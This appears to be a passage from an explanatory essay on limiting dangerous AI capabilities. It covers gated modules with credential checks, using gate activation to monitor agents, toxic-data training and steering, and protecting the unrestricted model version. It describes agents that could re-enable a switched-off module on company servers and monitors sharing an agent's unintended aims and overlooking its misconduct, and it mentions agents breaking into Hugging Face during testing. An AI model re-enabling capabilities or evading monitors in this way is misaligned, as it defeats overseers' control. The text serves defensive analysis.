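*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes using such modules to control who gets an answer, because a request to explain how antibodies recognise a virus may be harmless or harmful depending on who asks. A model that judges only the text cannot reliably tell which, and an attacker can split a forbidden question into several ordinary ones.

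In this design, the model has a small virology module behind a *gate*, a component that learns to switch the module on whenever the answer needs it. When the gate opens, ordinary software checks whether the user has the right credentials, such as a confirmed position at a research institution. If not, the software stops the model and tells the user what verification is missing. Borderline cases go ahead, but the system records them for later review.

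The gate is meant to solve a problem with separate monitors. A company that wants fast answers uses a small program to check them, and a more capable model can produce dangerous text that the small program fails to recognize. With the gate, the detector is part of the model. The model has to open the gate to use the knowledge behind it, so training rewards accurate detection. Wybitul has proposed this design but hasn't built it. Its weak point is probably the shared part of the model. In GRAM, that part learned from half of the specialist text, and a model that can answer from what it learned there doesn't need to open the gate.

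The proposal is about users, but the gate might be more useful for monitoring agents. If an agent that is supposed to reconcile invoices opens its virology or hacking module, a monitor can raise an alarm without understanding what the agent wrote. But an agent working for a verified customer would set off no alarm, because the customer's credentials cover it, so the company would have to grant access by task as well as by person. Anthropic's two-tier release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 couldn't support this kind of monitoring, since the full ability was in the weights in both tiers.

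### What a model learns from toxic text

These methods assume that the public version is better off without the dangerous material. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind WMDP, found an exception for toxic language. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The toxic share ranged from zero to 25 percent.

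Training on more 4chan text made the models more toxic before any treatment, but also better at detecting toxicity. Linear probes identified toxicity from their activations about one percentage point more accurately on average, and the improvement was much larger in a few parts of the network. Li and colleagues then applied activation steering, pushing 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model ran. Up to a point, models trained on more toxic text were less toxic after steering, and they kept more of their general ability than models treated with other methods.

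Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert,$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions, each of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares one completely. In a toy model with 12 patterns squeezed into 4 dimensions, a pattern that was rare in training was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as its share of the data rose. Steering a model away from an entangled concept also disturbs whatever shares its direction. A model that has barely seen toxic language is therefore hard to correct without side effects.

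This carries over to dangerous knowledge only in part. Steering suppresses a behavior without removing it, so anyone with the weights can switch the steering off and get back the untreated model, which in this case is more toxic than if the developer had filtered. That may be tolerable for insults, which people can write without help, but it would not be for nerve agents, where a malicious user lacks the knowledge itself. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between tendencies and precise facts, and Tice and colleagues also expect filtering to be useful for technical subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* showed, for medicine, that a model can also learn to refuse questions on a subject it was never trained on.

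The result on detection is more likely to carry over, and detection is what a monitor does. A monitor trained on a lot of text about weapons or break-ins should recognise them better, and the usual objection to such training doesn't apply because the public can't query the monitor. Siddiqui and colleagues take from Li's paper the worry that deleting bad examples leaves a developer with less control. That worry seems most justified for deception by an AI system, because deception, like toxicity, is a tendency.

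### Guarding the capable version

Keeping a second, more capable version makes capability limits less of a burden on defenders, evaluators and monitors, but it concentrates the danger instead of removing it. Whoever steals that version gets everything the developer took out of the public one, and could publish it. Still, a company can defend a single installation better than a service that runs in dozens of data centres for millions of customers. Modules help because the developer can store them apart from the rest of the model, so a thief who takes only the public part would have to retrain it to regain the missing capabilities. But a module 6 percent of the model's size is much easier to smuggle out than the whole model.

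The danger a more capable version would pose if it were misaligned depends on its job. A monitor only reads another agent's work and judges it. It doesn't need internet access, passwords or the ability to run code, so a company can leave its knowledge intact while giving it almost no access. Evaluators can't restrict a model this way, because they have to find out what it can do with tools. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for that reason when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A version without safeguards is most dangerous during testing, so the company should use its strongest sandboxes there.

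Another drawback of using the capable version as a monitor is that two versions from one training run share most of their weights. If training gave the shared weights unintended aims, the monitor probably has them too, and it may overlook behavior in an agent that it would have engaged in itself. An older model from a different run is less likely to share those aims, but it is also weaker, which brings back the gap that Wybitul hoped to close.

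Gradient routing could in principle confine tendencies, as well as knowledge, to one part of a model. In a toy experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to walk to two kinds of square on a grid, and routed each habit into a different module using labels on only 1 percent of the data. They then deleted one module to steer the agent towards the kind of square they wanted. Nobody has yet done this with something like deception in a language model, where it is much less clear which examples show the unwanted habit.

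A company also has to decide whether to delete a module from its agents' weights or only switch it off. Switching it off lets one set of weights serve everyone, and it is good enough against a customer who can only send prompts. But Roland and colleagues show that turning a module's weight back up from zero to one restores the ability to the level of an ordinary model, and an agent that works on the company's own servers might find that setting. The company should delete the module from the copy such agents run on and keep the complete model on machines they can't reach.
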